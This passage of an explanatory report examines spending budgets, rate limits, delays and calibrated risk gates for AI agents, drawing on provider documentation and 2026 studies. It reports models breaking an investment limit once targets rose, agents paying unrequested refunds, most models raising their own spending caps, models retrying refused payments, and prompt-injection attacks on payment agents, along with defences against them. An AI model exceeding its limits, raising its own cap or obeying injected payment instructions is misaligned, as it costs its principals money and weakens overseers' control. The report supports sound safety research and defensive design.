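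Slow harm raises a different problem, because a slower agent may take longer to attract attention. People often notice a fault only when the damage becomes large enough. If they notice at a loss of D and need S minutes to stop the agent, the total harm is about

D + r × h × S

Suppose people notice a problem after $1,000 of harm (D) and take another 10 minutes to stop the agent (S). An agent that makes ten $50 mistakes a minute does $6,000 of harm. At one mistake a minute it does $1,500, so slowing it by a factor of ten reduces the harm by a factor of only four. The slower agent might even do more harm if people rely on an alarm for unusual speed, because an alarm set at five actions a minute would catch only the faster one.

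Rate limits on individual agents also give people little time to step in when there are many agents. A hundred agents that each take one action a minute can together make mistakes costing $150,000 in half an hour, so agents that work together need a limit on their combined rate, just as they need a shared budget.

### Too many alerts for the reviewers

Reaction time also depends on how busy the reviewers are. A reviewer who handles one alert a minute can deal with 60 an hour. If agents generate 90 an hour, the backlog grows by 30 every hour and reaches 240 after an eight-hour day. A new alert at that point has to wait four hours. During that wait, the agent that makes a $50 mistake every minute can do $12,000 of harm.

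Delays become long even before the reviewer reaches full capacity. In a standard queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and vary in how long they take to review, the average time from arrival to decision is 1/(m − a) hours. Here m is the number of alerts the reviewer can handle in an hour and a is the number that arrive. If the reviewer can handle 60 alerts an hour, the average is 10 minutes when 54 arrive each hour and one hour when 59 do. This is one of the better arguments for slowing agents down, since a small reduction in their activity can greatly shorten delays when the reviewer is busy.

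At a large company, no realistic number of reviewers could read everything. After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access. The search flagged 9.2 million, which would take one person about 77 years of full-time work to review at one minute each. Anthropic had Claude review them, and Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Human review is also too expensive for small payments. Srivastava and Paul put the cost of one review at 143 times the median payment in the system they studied.

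### When delay is expensive

Slowing an agent down can do more harm than it prevents when the work is urgent. Suppose an agent has to block 300 stolen bank cards, each of which loses $5 a minute until it is blocked. At ten cards a minute, the agent finishes in half an hour and the losses come to about $22,600. At one card a minute, it takes five hours and the losses come to about $226,000. The slower speed adds about $203,000 in losses, far more than the $13,500 that the same reduction in speed saved in the refund example.

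A weighted limit can largely avoid this problem. Blocking a card is easy to reverse, so it could have a low weight or a separate, faster limit, while issuing a refund keeps a higher weight. During the 2010 trading pause, the exchange carried out no trades, but traders could still cancel orders. An agent that has reached its limit should likewise be able to cancel a scheduled email or report a problem. Whoever sets the faster limit must make sure it covers only actions that are safe to take quickly, because a mistaken block on a card can leave someone unable to pay for a train home.

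### Delays, undo periods and staged release

A delay before an action takes effect can protect against a single serious mistake, which a rate limit can't do. If software holds every action for d minutes and people can cancel whatever is still waiting, the bound becomes

harm before intervention ≤ r × h × max(0, T − d)

If an agent issues ten $50 refunds a minute and people take 30 minutes to step in, holding each refund for 20 minutes reduces the largest possible loss from $15,000 to $5,000, and holding it for 30 minutes reduces the loss to zero. The agent can keep working at full speed during the hold unless its next step depends on the result. But a 30-minute hold would hardly help with a fault that nobody notices for 60 days. At one $50 refund a minute, it would prevent $1,500 of a $4.32 million loss.

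Delaying every action would annoy people who need a quick reply. A company could delay only irreversible actions, which were about 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. It could also require a person to approve them, as GitHub allows for starting sensitive workflows. A delayed action goes ahead unless someone notices a problem and objects in time. Requiring approval removes that deadline, but work stops when no reviewer is available.

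An undo period is better than a delay when the action is reversible and people need weeks to notice a mistake. If a deleted file stays in a trash folder for 30 days, its owner has that long to notice it's gone, and the agent doesn't have to wait. However, the company pays for the extra storage, and private data it meant to erase stays on its computers longer. An undo period is much less useful for a message, because the company can't make the recipient forget it.

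Developers can also have an agent stop automatically after a set time, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem. GitHub lets them set a date or a number of hours after which a workflow no longer starts its agent. With a limit of 48 hours, the agent that makes one $50 mistake a minute could do at most $144,000 of harm before the deadline, plus any harm from a run still under way at that point. Someone has to renew the permission for legitimate work to continue, and an employee who renews it every two days without looking at the results would remove the protection.

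For large batches of similar actions, staged release usually gives people more useful information than a uniform slowdown. An agent that has to tell 10,000 customers about a new price could write to 100 of them, wait a day for complaints, and then write to the rest. The other 9,900 would get the news a day late, but if a wrong price costs the company $50 per customer, catching the mistake on the first day would limit the loss to $5,000 instead of $500,000.

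However, the early stages have to be able to reveal the fault. Knight installed its new software on a few servers at a time, starting on July 27, 2012. A technician missed one server, and Knight didn't have a second person check the work. The orders that reactivated the old code began to arrive only on August 1, so Knight got no warning in the days between the stages.

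## What have budgets on tested and deployed agents shown?

Knight Capital's $2 million limit failed because the firm had never connected it to anything that could block an order. Companies using AI agents can make a similar mistake, because some AI providers' spending limits only trigger a notification, while others stop the spending.

### Alerts and hard limits

OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a guide for customers who use its models in their own software, distinguishes spend alerts from hard limits. A spend alert sends a notification when the month's spending reaches a chosen amount, but the agent keeps running. A hard limit makes the agent's requests fail until the next month begins or someone raises the limit. Customers can set hard limits for a single project or for their whole organisation.

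OpenAI's limits haven't always worked this way. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted its statement that once a project passed its monthly cap, "subsequent API requests will be rejected". He was pleased because he could now publish a demo without risking bankruptcy if it went viral. In the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quoted later wording from OpenAI that described a soft threshold that let requests continue. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed both the change and the error in the documentation. A company that set a cap in 2024 and never checked it again may have had only an alert for some time.

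Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* also distinguishes budgets that only send alerts from caps that pause a service. Each cap covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google enforces it using a quick estimate based on list prices, because actual costs can take more than a day to appear. When the estimate passes the cap, new requests stop, but requests already under way finish and the customer pays for them. Someone with the right permission can lift the cap early, but the service then has no working cap for the rest of the month unless someone also raises the amount.

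Hard limits can also take effect late. OpenAI warns that spending may slightly exceed the limit. Stephen and Babar (2026) write in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* that the delay for Google's Gemini models is about ten minutes and that customers pay for any excess. An agent that spends $3 a minute would therefore exceed its limit by about $30, and a hundred such agents by about $3,000. Google suggests setting the cap slightly below the most a customer can afford.

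Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier. Anthropic makes separate arrangements with its largest customers, and customers can set lower caps for themselves. Anthropic also limits requests and tokens per minute, and it sometimes applies a "ramp limit" to how quickly a customer's use of a model can grow. A ramp limit could slow an agent that suddenly starts a hundred helpers, even if the customer is far below its monthly cap.

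Providers also differ in whose spending they count. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* describes a monthly cap for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account. With Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, a company can cap each developer's spending by the day, week or month. The software warns developers when they pass 75% and 95% of the cap, and blocks the next request after they go over. But a spend limit on a customer's default workspace may not count spending by agents that run on Anthropic's Managed Agents service, or stop those agents. Only the limit for the whole organisation is certain to cover them.

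### Money and computation

Nearly all these limits measure money or computation, so they restrict harm only indirectly. Suppose an office agent has a monthly cap of $500 and each tool call costs 2 cents. It can then make 25,000 calls a month. If 0.8% of them are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, the cap allows about 200 irreversible actions a month.

Some limits don't count all the computation. For most models, Anthropic's per-minute limit on input leaves out text stored from an earlier request. A customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of them come from storage. The stated limit therefore doesn't cap how much an agent reads, though it is a reasonable way to manage the load on Anthropic's computers, because stored text takes less work to process.

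Software frameworks for building agents often limit the number of steps instead. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, all widely used, can stop an agent after a set number of turns. This prevents endless loops, but the cost of each turn can vary enormously. Khan ran the same task under several kinds of limit, with a target of $0.0054 per run. With step limits alone, spending reached about 14 times the target on Anthropic's models, which wrote longer replies.

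Payment limits are closer to harm budgets because the money an agent moves is often the main loss. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) describes digital wallets from the company Circle that let an owner cap how much an agent may move per transaction, day, week or month. Owners can also list the addresses that the agent may or may not pay. With a daily cap of $100, an agent that falls for a fake invoice can lose at most $100 that day. The cap would not limit the harm if the agent sent the fraudster a customer list.

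### A catalogue of overruns

Khan's catalogue of budget problems, from June 2026, is the most detailed public record of how these limits fail. It contains 63 confirmed overruns from 21 agent frameworks and related projects between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries are mostly requests for a budget feature or developers' admissions that their framework lacked one.

Khan looked for these cases on GitHub, where the developers and users of open-source software report faults. He chose English-language projects with at least 1,000 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) that either offered some kind of budget setting or had a report of runaway spending. He then searched their reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. Each entry includes a quotation from the original report. He sorted all 110 by cause:

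| Cause | Entries | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a step that keeps failing | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that are hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Sending more and more text with each request | 13 | 7 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No working budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings that the software silently ignores | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that multiply the cost | 6 | 2 |

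The delegation entries include the race in which several helpers check a shared balance before any of them has spent from it. Other cases have simpler causes. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spent $235 in four days because the step that condenses long conversations kept repeating. In another framework, a component meant to observe the agent used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. The largest loss, about $2,150 that one user spent unintentionally, makes up most of the catalogue's total.

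A second person classified the entries without seeing Khan's labels. The two raters agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed fault, an unfixed fault, a feature request or a developer's statement, with a Cohen's κ of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). For the eight causes, κ was only 0.44. The raters agreed fairly well on hidden costs and media but much less on the other causes, so the figure of 27 for repeated steps is approximate. The count of 63 is also uncertain. Khan points out that a question like "Can we control X?" can be either a feature request or a fault report, and classifying such questions differently would change the total.

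The catalogue can't show how often agents exceed their budgets. Khan selected projects partly because they had this problem, and nobody knows how many runs had no overrun. The 63 overruns across the 21 projects could be one in a thousand runs or one in a million. Many users probably never report an overrun, and companies with private software may report theirs only internally.

To check whether his search had created the pattern, Khan also examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without looking for budget problems. He again found 63 relevant reports (the matching number is a coincidence), spread across 12 of the 20 projects, or 60%. This makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to the first group. But Khan classified the second group by himself, and for more than half the reports he had read only the title and first comment. The 60% is also a share of projects, not of runs, so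 a project with millions of users counts even if only one of them had the problem.

Khan notes that developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of a report, but he found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it. People rarely report charges they avoided, so he may have missed overruns that were prevented.

### When the charge arrives too late

An agent can exceed a dollar limit even when every calculation is correct. Suppose it has spent 95 cents of a $1 budget. Because 5 cents remain, the software allows another call. The call costs 40 cents, and the software stops the agent only after the total has reached $1.35. Khan compared five common controls, three that counted steps and two that counted dollars, on a task with a budget of 2 cents. All five overspent in all 30 runs. Software that reserved an estimate of the cost before each call never overspent.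 For a single agent, a four-line program that used the same estimate was just as effective, so counting the cost before the call mattered more than how sophisticated the software was.

Reserving money in advance ties up more than is spent, because a safe estimate has to be high. Khan's standard method sets aside about four to six times what a call costs. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day at 50 cents each would commit about $3,000 a day to spend $500. When Khan lowered the budget to about half a cent, his software refused to start the task, while the controls that charged afterwards went over budget every time. Asking the AI provider to count the tokens first makes the estimate nearly exact, but adds 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

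The estimate also depends on knowing the most that a call can cost. A developer can usually cap the length of a model's reply, but reasoning models write a long hidden text before they answer, and providers charge for it. According to Khan, the usual cap doesn't limit this hidden text. Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens and the developer caps the reply at 500 tokens. The estimate is half a cent, but if the model first writes 20,000 hidden tokens, the call costs 20.5 cents, 41 times the estimate. Khan reports that first attempts to allow for hidden reasoning can be wrong by a factor of ten. For these models, he recommends relying mainly on the provider's setting for how long a model may reason, with the budget as a backup.

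A ledger can also understate spending. The software normally gets the cost of a call from a report the provider sends at the end. If a user cancels a reply halfway through, that report may never arrive, although the provider may still charge for the text it produced. Companies can find such gaps by comparing the ledger with the bill, but only after the agent has spent the money.

### Do models keep to a limit that gets in their way?

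These failures mostly come from faults in the software around the model. But many limits on agents are only instructions that the model has to follow. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models on 828 simulated business decisions in which the easiest way to do well was to break a rule.

In one group of cases, the agent manages an investment fund that may put only a set share of its money, such as 20%, into any one asset. A risky holding has been performing well, so it is tempting to buy more, but doing so would take the fund over the limit. The agent trades by calling tools, and a program then checks the trade against the limit. Each case has three versions. In the first, the agent has a target for returns and nobody suggests breaking the limit. In the second, the user explicitly asks the agent to break it. In the third, someone else in the scenario,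 such as a manager or client, presses the agent to break it.

| Model | Nobody asks | User asks | Someone else presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94% | 0% | 81% |

The figures are the share of actions that broke the limit, excluding runs in which the agent took no action. Portfolio cases make up about 12% of the benchmark, so each figure probably rests on only about 16 different cases, each of which Ling and colleagues ran three times. With so few cases, a gap of a few points means little, but the gap between 2% and 94% is far too wide to be chance. The models tested were no longer the newest when the results came out in November 2026.

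GPT-5.4-mini broke the limit in 92% of its actions when nobody mentioned breaking it, but never when the user asked it to, probably because the request drew attention to the rule. Testing the model only by asking it to break the limit would have made it look safe.

The pattern doesn't hold for every rule. In cases about the legal minimum wage, the models rarely set an illegal wage unprompted (25% of the time at most). When the user asked for an illegal wage, between 44% and 100% of the wages they set were illegal. Refusing to break one limit on request is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse to break another.

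Ling and colleagues also ran longer tests of 30 periods, in which the agent remembered earlier periods and its target rose every ten periods. With the fund, all eight models stayed within the limit for the first ten periods. The target then rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve. The average violation rate was 87.5% in the next ten periods and 84% in the last ten. No model broke the limit in a matched set of runs where the target never rose.

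GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 had the best records in the single decisions, but once the target rose, GPT-5.4 broke the limit every time and GLM-5 broke it in 90% and then 100% of its actions. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke it least often, in 20% and then 45% of its actions. In the corresponding wage test, these three models never paid an illegal wage, even when the target required one. The other five did so in 47% to 100% of their actions in the last ten periods.

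The change was sudden for seven of the eight fund managers, and Ling and colleagues warn that an alarm triggered by a gradual rise in violations would sound only after the damage. A person had also set the impossible target that caused the breaches. An agent given such a target should tell its principal that it is impossible, and a principal who raises a target should check that the agent can still meet it within its limits. If the trading software had blocked purchases above the limit, it would have prevented all the breaches, although the agents would still have missed their targets.

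### A limit that held and refunds that shouldn't have happened

The refund test in *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* also shows the benefit of an enforced limit. Agents were supposed to pass a $1,200 refund request to a person without paying anything. Skilder's $500 limit held throughout, although agents made nine unrequested $500 refunds in 60 runs. The researchers gave the same task to agents in three other setups, none of which had a limit in the software.

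| Setup | Handled correctly | Software limit |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with every tool | 3 of 60 | None |
| A coordinator with four specialist agents | 57 of 60 | None |
| A coordinator with one support agent | 54 of 60 | None |
| Skilder | 48 of 60 | $500 per refund |

The agent with every tool paid a refund in 54 runs. If each was for the full amount, that would come to $64,800, compared with $4,500 for the nine refunds under Skilder. Skilder's software limit reduced the money lost to bad judgement but did not improve the judgement. The coordinators had no such limit, yet they handled more requests correctly than Skilder did. Their specialists had clear instructions about their role and usually followed them.

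Agents tried to exceed Skilder's $500 refund limit in only one of 60 runs, and the software blocked the attempt. The researchers work for the company that makes Skilder, and they used a simulation of its controls. The result is easy to believe because blocking refunds above a fixed amount is simple, but this test alone is little evidence of how the limit would hold up against an agent that kept trying.

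Qwen 3.5 made seven of the nine unwanted refunds, and Ministral 3 made the other two. The setup with a coordinator and one support agent produced six more $500 refunds, four of them from Claude Opus 4.7, even though it had no software limit. The agents probably took the figure from their instructions and treated the most they could pay as a reasonable amount to offer. A designer could prevent this by also requiring a manager's approval, or the customer's acceptance, before any partial refund.

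### Attackers and payment limits

The agents in the refund test faced an ordinary customer, while those in *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) faced attempts to steal money. The attacks came from a public contest, with a $6,500 prize pool, to talk a payment agent into sending money where it shouldn't go. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of them against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In half of the planned runs the model acted alone, and in the other half software developed by Uchibeke's company checked each payment against a written policy before it went through.

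In the main comparison, the policies allowed payments of up to $500, $1,000 or $2,500 to one or three named recipients. Without the software check, the models paid someone not named in the policy in 140 of 76,842 runs, about one in 550. With the check in place, none of the 69,297 runs included such a payment. Payments to permitted recipients still went through in 25,370 of those runs.

This is strong evidence for checking recipients, but much weaker evidence about limits on amounts. Of the 187 payments the software refused, 148 had the wrong recipient and only 13 broke a limit. The 140 failures were all payments to the wrong recipient, so they don't show how often the models alone would have paid too much. Uchibeke also didn't include honest customers, so we can't tell from his results how many legitimate payments the check would block.

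The figure of one in 550 depends heavily on a few attackers. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions in this comparison, and a single session accounted for 67. More inventive attackers or a larger prize could have produced a very different rate. Uchibeke calculates that the check's perfect record is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.38% per session.

In a separate test, the policy allowed no payments and the instructions told the models to try anyway. In the 4,960 runs where they tried, the software refused 9,385 payments, nearly two per run. The models often tried again after a refusal. These attempts did no harm because the software refused every one, but a limit that doesn't count refused calls would never have stopped the models from trying.

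*FinVault* covers a wider range of attacks, on tasks such as approving loans, checking identities and settling payments. Across 31 simulated workplaces, the share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50% against Qwen3-Max. The researchers give no separate result for spending limits, but they do show how repeated attempts add up. They tried eight kinds of attack on each of 107 weaknesses, and at least one of the eight succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 on 26% of the weaknesses. If an agent's resistance is a budget's only protection, the number of attempts an attacker can make matters almost as much as the success rate of each.

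### Mistake, pursuit of the task or evasion?

An agent may exceed a limit by mistake, because it miscalculates or has never seen the limit. It may also knowingly exceed the limit to complete its task, or deliberately evade it, for example by disguising a payment. These causes call for different remedies, but most of the evidence doesn't show which one applies.

The overruns Khan describes look mainly like mistakes, many of them by the developers. No motive is needed to explain an agent that repeats a failed step all night or a framework that ignores a setting. His sources wouldn't reveal a motive anyway, because users who report a surprising bill usually know little about why the model acted as it did. Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic reported in October 2026, also broke no explicit instruction, because nobody had told the model not to submit forms.

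Ling and colleagues can say more about the cause of the breaches because they used matched runs. The same models stayed within the fund's limit for 30 periods when the target didn't rise, so the higher target caused the breaches, which can't be due simply to an inability to follow the rule. But the scores for these cases come from the trades alone, so they don't show whether a model considered the limit and overrode it or lost track of it while pursuing the target. A reminder of the limit before each trade might help a model that lost track of it, but would probably do little for one that overrode it.

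The $500 refunds are just as ambiguous. They were within the limit, so evasion is unlikely, but an agent might have misread its instructions or chosen to put the customer first.

Uchibeke says he doesn't judge intent, but 112 of his 140 failures came from attack messages that made it appear a check had already approved the recipient. The models in those runs seem to have been mistaken about the facts, which is why software that looked up the real recipient was unaffected.

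A model is less likely to change a limit by accident than to overlook one. Breckenridge and colleagues found that nine of ten models raised their own spending cap in at least one run on a live wallet product. A cap therefore offers little protection if the agent can change it. The result doesn't show that the models intended to escape control, since an agent could raise its cap simply to finish its task.

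Better experiments could separate the reasons agents exceed their limits. Researchers could show the agent its remaining allowance before every action, which should reduce mistakes, and give it an easy way to report that a task is impossible within the limit. If the agent still went over, that would be harder to explain as a mistake or the result of an impossible task. If it also hid what it had done, the evidence of evasion would be much stronger. Reading the agent's written reasoning can also help, as it did for Srivastava and Paul's detectors.

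## Can limits on accumulated risk be set from data?

People set nearly every number in the limits described so far by hand, including the weight of 4 on a deletion and the $500 cap on refunds. A company whose agents have finished thousands of tasks could calculate some of these numbers from its records. Three systems from October and November 2026 are meant to replace hand-set limits with calculated ones. One bases its limits on how much agents normally do in similar tasks, another on how often past runs caused harm, and the third on a sample of how badly the next action could turn out.

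### Limits based on ordinary tasks

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, built a monitor to protect agents from malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and files. RATION follows the JASON panel's 2004 proposal to count risk against a limit, but takes the limit from past tasks. It works as follows:

1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as payments or scheduling.
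2. For each category, the software lists the tools that agents used and records how many tool calls, write actions and tokens each run took. A write action is one that changes data or contacts an outsider.
3. The software sets a limit on each of these three quantities at the 95th percentile, the level that 95% of past runs stayed within. With fewer than 20 past runs, the limit is the highest figure seen.
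4. When a new request arrives, a language model picks its category and extracts any limits the user stated, such as a named recipient or a maximum of two messages.
5. The monitor checks every tool call before it runs. It blocks a call that breaks a stated limit or uses a tool missing from the category's list. If a call would pass one of the three activity limits, the monitor holds it and tells the agent to reconsider.

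The activity limits describe what is usual, which may not be safe. About 5% of past runs exceed each limit, so if new tasks resemble old ones, between 5% and 15% of legitimate tasks will exceed at least one of the three. That is a good reason to warn an agent that exceeds a limit rather than stop it. RATION avoids choosing harm weights only by giving every write action the same weight, so sending a lunch invitation counts as much as deleting a database.

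Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks, of which DTap was the hardest. Each pair of figures gives the result without RATION, then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
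| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

Agents still did almost as much useful work. The largest drop was 5 points, on AgentDyn, where the margin of error is about 12 points. A stricter defence, which chooses the agent's tools before the agent reads anything from outside, cut the attack success rate on DTap to 11.2%, but agents using it completed only 27.3% of their tasks under attack.

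Most of the protection came from the limits that users had stated. Du and colleagues showed this by adding the controls one at a time:

| Controls in place | Attacks that succeeded, DTap telecom tasks | Attacks that succeeded, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 53.7% |
| Users' limits on single actions | 17.2% | 22.4% |
| Also users' limits on totals | 14.7% | 9.1% |
| Also the list of usual tools | 6.4% | 5.9% |
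| Also the activity limits | 6.4% | 1.4% |

The activity limits stopped no further attacks on the telecom tasks. On AgentDyn they stopped more attacks, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 63.6% to 57.3%. The choice of percentile made little difference. On AgentDyn, 1.1% of attacks succeeded with limits at the 80th percentile and 1.0% with limits at the highest value seen. Past data was therefore useful mainly for showing which tools a task needs, and much less for setting numerical limits.

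The results on AgentDyn and AgentDojo also depend on an older model, GPT-4.1. Without any defence, at most 0.2% of attacks on the newer GPT-5.4 succeeded on these two benchmarks, so there was almost nothing for a defence to prevent. GPT-5.4 was still vulnerable on DTap and ASB.

Activity limits may be better suited to agents that act unsafely without an attacker. Du and colleagues made a requested web page unavailable in 12 tasks. Without protection, the agent did something unsafe in 10 of them, typically by probing parts of the site that nobody had asked it to visit. With RATION, it did so in none. Each extra attempt looks reasonable by itself, so only the number of attempts is suspicious. The sample is small, though, and the test didn't separate the effect of the activity limits from that of the other controls.

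### A limit that rises after each warning

Whenever the monitor holds a call for passing an activity limit, it raises that limit by half. Its message invites the agent to propose the same call again if the call is necessary, and a held call doesn't count towards the total. After k warnings, a limit that started at L has become

L × 1.5ᵏ

After six warnings it is about 11 times its original size. Suppose that a category's limit is 10 write actions and an agent sets out to delete 200 files one at a time. The monitor holds the 11th deletion, then the 16th, 23rd, 34th, 51st, 76th, 114th and 171st. An agent that repeats its request each time deletes all 200 files after eight warnings, and four more warnings would take it past 1,000. (A single script that deletes them all would count as one write action.)

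So the activity limits are reminders and don't cap the total. They can help an agent that has followed a malicious instruction, because the message sends it back to the user's original request. Du and colleagues chose the rule for tests with no person available, and they expect a deployed system to ask the user. A designer could also cap the total at 2.25 times the starting figure by allowing only two increases.

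### Stopping rules based on past harm

A record of ordinary activity doesn't show how much harm the activity did. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) starts from logged harm instead. Its basic method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), is a form of conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to limit future ones without assuming a particular probability distribution.

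A scoring program gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1. A gate lets the action through if its score is at most λ. At the first higher score, the gate ends the run and hands it to a person or an isolated test environment. To choose λ, CARB takes n logged runs in which no gate operated and replays them with each of 101 possible values, plus a setting that stops everything. For run i, Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if any harm on a fixed list happened before the gate would have stopped the run, and 0 otherwise. CARB then picks the largest λ for which

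(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ))/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the share of harmful runs that the company will tolerate. The extra 1 treats the next run as if it were certain to be harmful. With 492 logged runs and an α of 5%, the gate may let through at most 23 harmful runs from the log, because 24/493 is just under 5% and 25/493 is just over.

The next run is guaranteed to have at most a probability α of causing a listed harm before the gate stops it. This guarantee requires the logged runs and the next run to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them was equally likely. Actions within a run may depend on each other in any way.

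CARB's gate limits each action's score. Despite the name, it keeps no running total while the agent works, although earlier events can raise an action's score. The guarantee is an average over possible logs and future runs, so a particular week can be worse. It applies to each run separately, so under a 5% guarantee, a company that does 1,000 runs a month could have about 50 harmful ones.

### How harmless steps hide harmful runs

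CARB counts harmful runs because a count of harmful actions can be misleading. *CORA* (2026), a system for agents that operate phone apps, applies the same kind of formula to single actions. The paper describes a 1% setting under which, on average, no more than 1% of the agent's unsupervised actions are harmful. But small risks add up over a run, as they do under Bilal and colleagues' per-action limit. At that 1% rate, about 39% of runs with 50 independent actions would include a harmful one.

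Harmless actions can dilute the rate much further. Suppose every run has 50 actions and, in 30% of runs, the last one leaks a private file. Only 0.6% of actions are harmful, so the agent meets the 1% limit. Reading another 50 files before each leak would lower the rate even more without preventing any leaks. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that if runs have at least 1/α actions, the rate of harmful actions can stay within a limit of α while the share of harmful runs is anything up to 100%.

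They found the same effect in agents' logs. They used 984 runs from each of two small language models, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, on AgentDojo, where hidden instructions are meant to divert agents from office tasks. For each model, they split the runs in half at random 200 times, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. A threshold based on harmful steps kept Qwen2.5's rate of harmful steps at 2.7%, under a budget of 5%. But 13.3% of its runs were harmful, the same share as with no gate. With thresholds based on whole runs, the average share of harmful runs stayed within budget.

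Averaging over the parts of a single action causes the same problem. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the separate fields of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and its text. Destination fields, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of the total. An average limit of 1% across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of destination fields, if every violation fell there. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, yet the software let through every destination field that an attacker had changed. Rahman and colleagues gave each type of field its own limit, which solves the problem when there are enough examples of each type.

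### What calibration costs in useful work

A threshold that limits harm can also stop most legitimate work. Without a gate, Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its AgentDojo tasks. Yu and colleagues tried to improve on CARB with G-CARB, which gives the scoring program only the earlier records that connect private data to the proposed action. If an agent reads a certificate, copies part of it into a note and then tries to email the note, the program receives those three steps but nothing about an unrelated task in between. The list of harms still covers the whole run.

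With a 5% budget, this raised Qwen2.5's task completion rate by about 10 percentage points compared with showing the program everything. Choosing the same number of earlier records at random worked about as well. With random records, 3.5% of runs were harmful, the gate stopped 51.5% of runs, and the agent completed 16.8% of its tasks. G-CARB had the same rate of harm and stopped almost the same number of runs. For Qwen3, both methods stopped about 99% of runs at a 5% budget.

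This is probably because the scoring program adds points for any private data or suspicious text in the records it sees, even if the proposed action has nothing to do with them, so any shorter history lowers the scores. Choosing the right records did matter in a set of artificial runs with unrelated private data. Every method stopped all the leaks, but the gate also stopped two thirds of the harmless runs with random records, one third with the full history, and none with G-CARB. Those runs show how G-CARB can help, but the AgentDojo results give no sign that it helps in practice.

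The scoring program still uses a table of weights that Yu and colleagues set by hand. A financial action adds 0.35 to the score, an irreversible one 0.24, and a link from private data to an outgoing message 0.52. But mistakes in this table do less damage than in an ordinary ledger. If somebody set the weight on irreversible actions to 0, harmful runs would pass the gate in the replay, and CARB would lower λ until few enough got through. As long as future runs resemble those in the log, bad weights cause more unnecessary stops rather than more harm.

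### Limiting the worst outcomes

The average cost of an action can look small because disasters are rare. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, base their limit on the most costly possible outcomes. Their system, TAS, starts each run with a budget of 20 and its ledger, C, at zero. Before a proposed action, it has the model generate 200 possible outputs, estimates the cost of each and sorts them. It then takes M, a weighted average of the 11 highest, and checks whether

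M ≤ 20 − C

If M is below the remaining budget, the action goes ahead. If the two are equal, TAS allows the action and then ends the run. If M is higher, TAS rejects the action and the agent tries another. After about three failed attempts, the run ends with a standard safe reply.

Suppose 12 units remain and, of 200 sampled outcomes, 190 cost 1 and ten cost 30. The average is 2.45, so a rule based on averages would allow the action. M is about 27, which is more than the 12 units left, so TAS rejects it. M is close to the expected shortfall that bank regulators adopted in 2016, because the weights on the 11 outcomes differ by no more than about 5%.

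In tests on ASB with four models, TAS reduced the average success rate of attacks in the user's own prompt from 76.9% to 45.2%, and of attacks hidden in outside text from 48.6% to 29.7%. When there was no attack, the models completed about as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo, the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o fell from 47.5% to 3.9%. Pan and colleagues also tried a version that used the average cost in place of M. With that version, attacks in the prompt succeeded 79% of the time on average, which was no better than having no defence.

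This supports the focus on bad outcomes, but another comparison is harder to explain. When Pan and colleagues removed the weighting, the success rate of prompt attacks on GPT-5.2 rose from 48.4% to 63%. That is a surprisingly large change for such nearly equal weights, so something else may also have differed between the versions.

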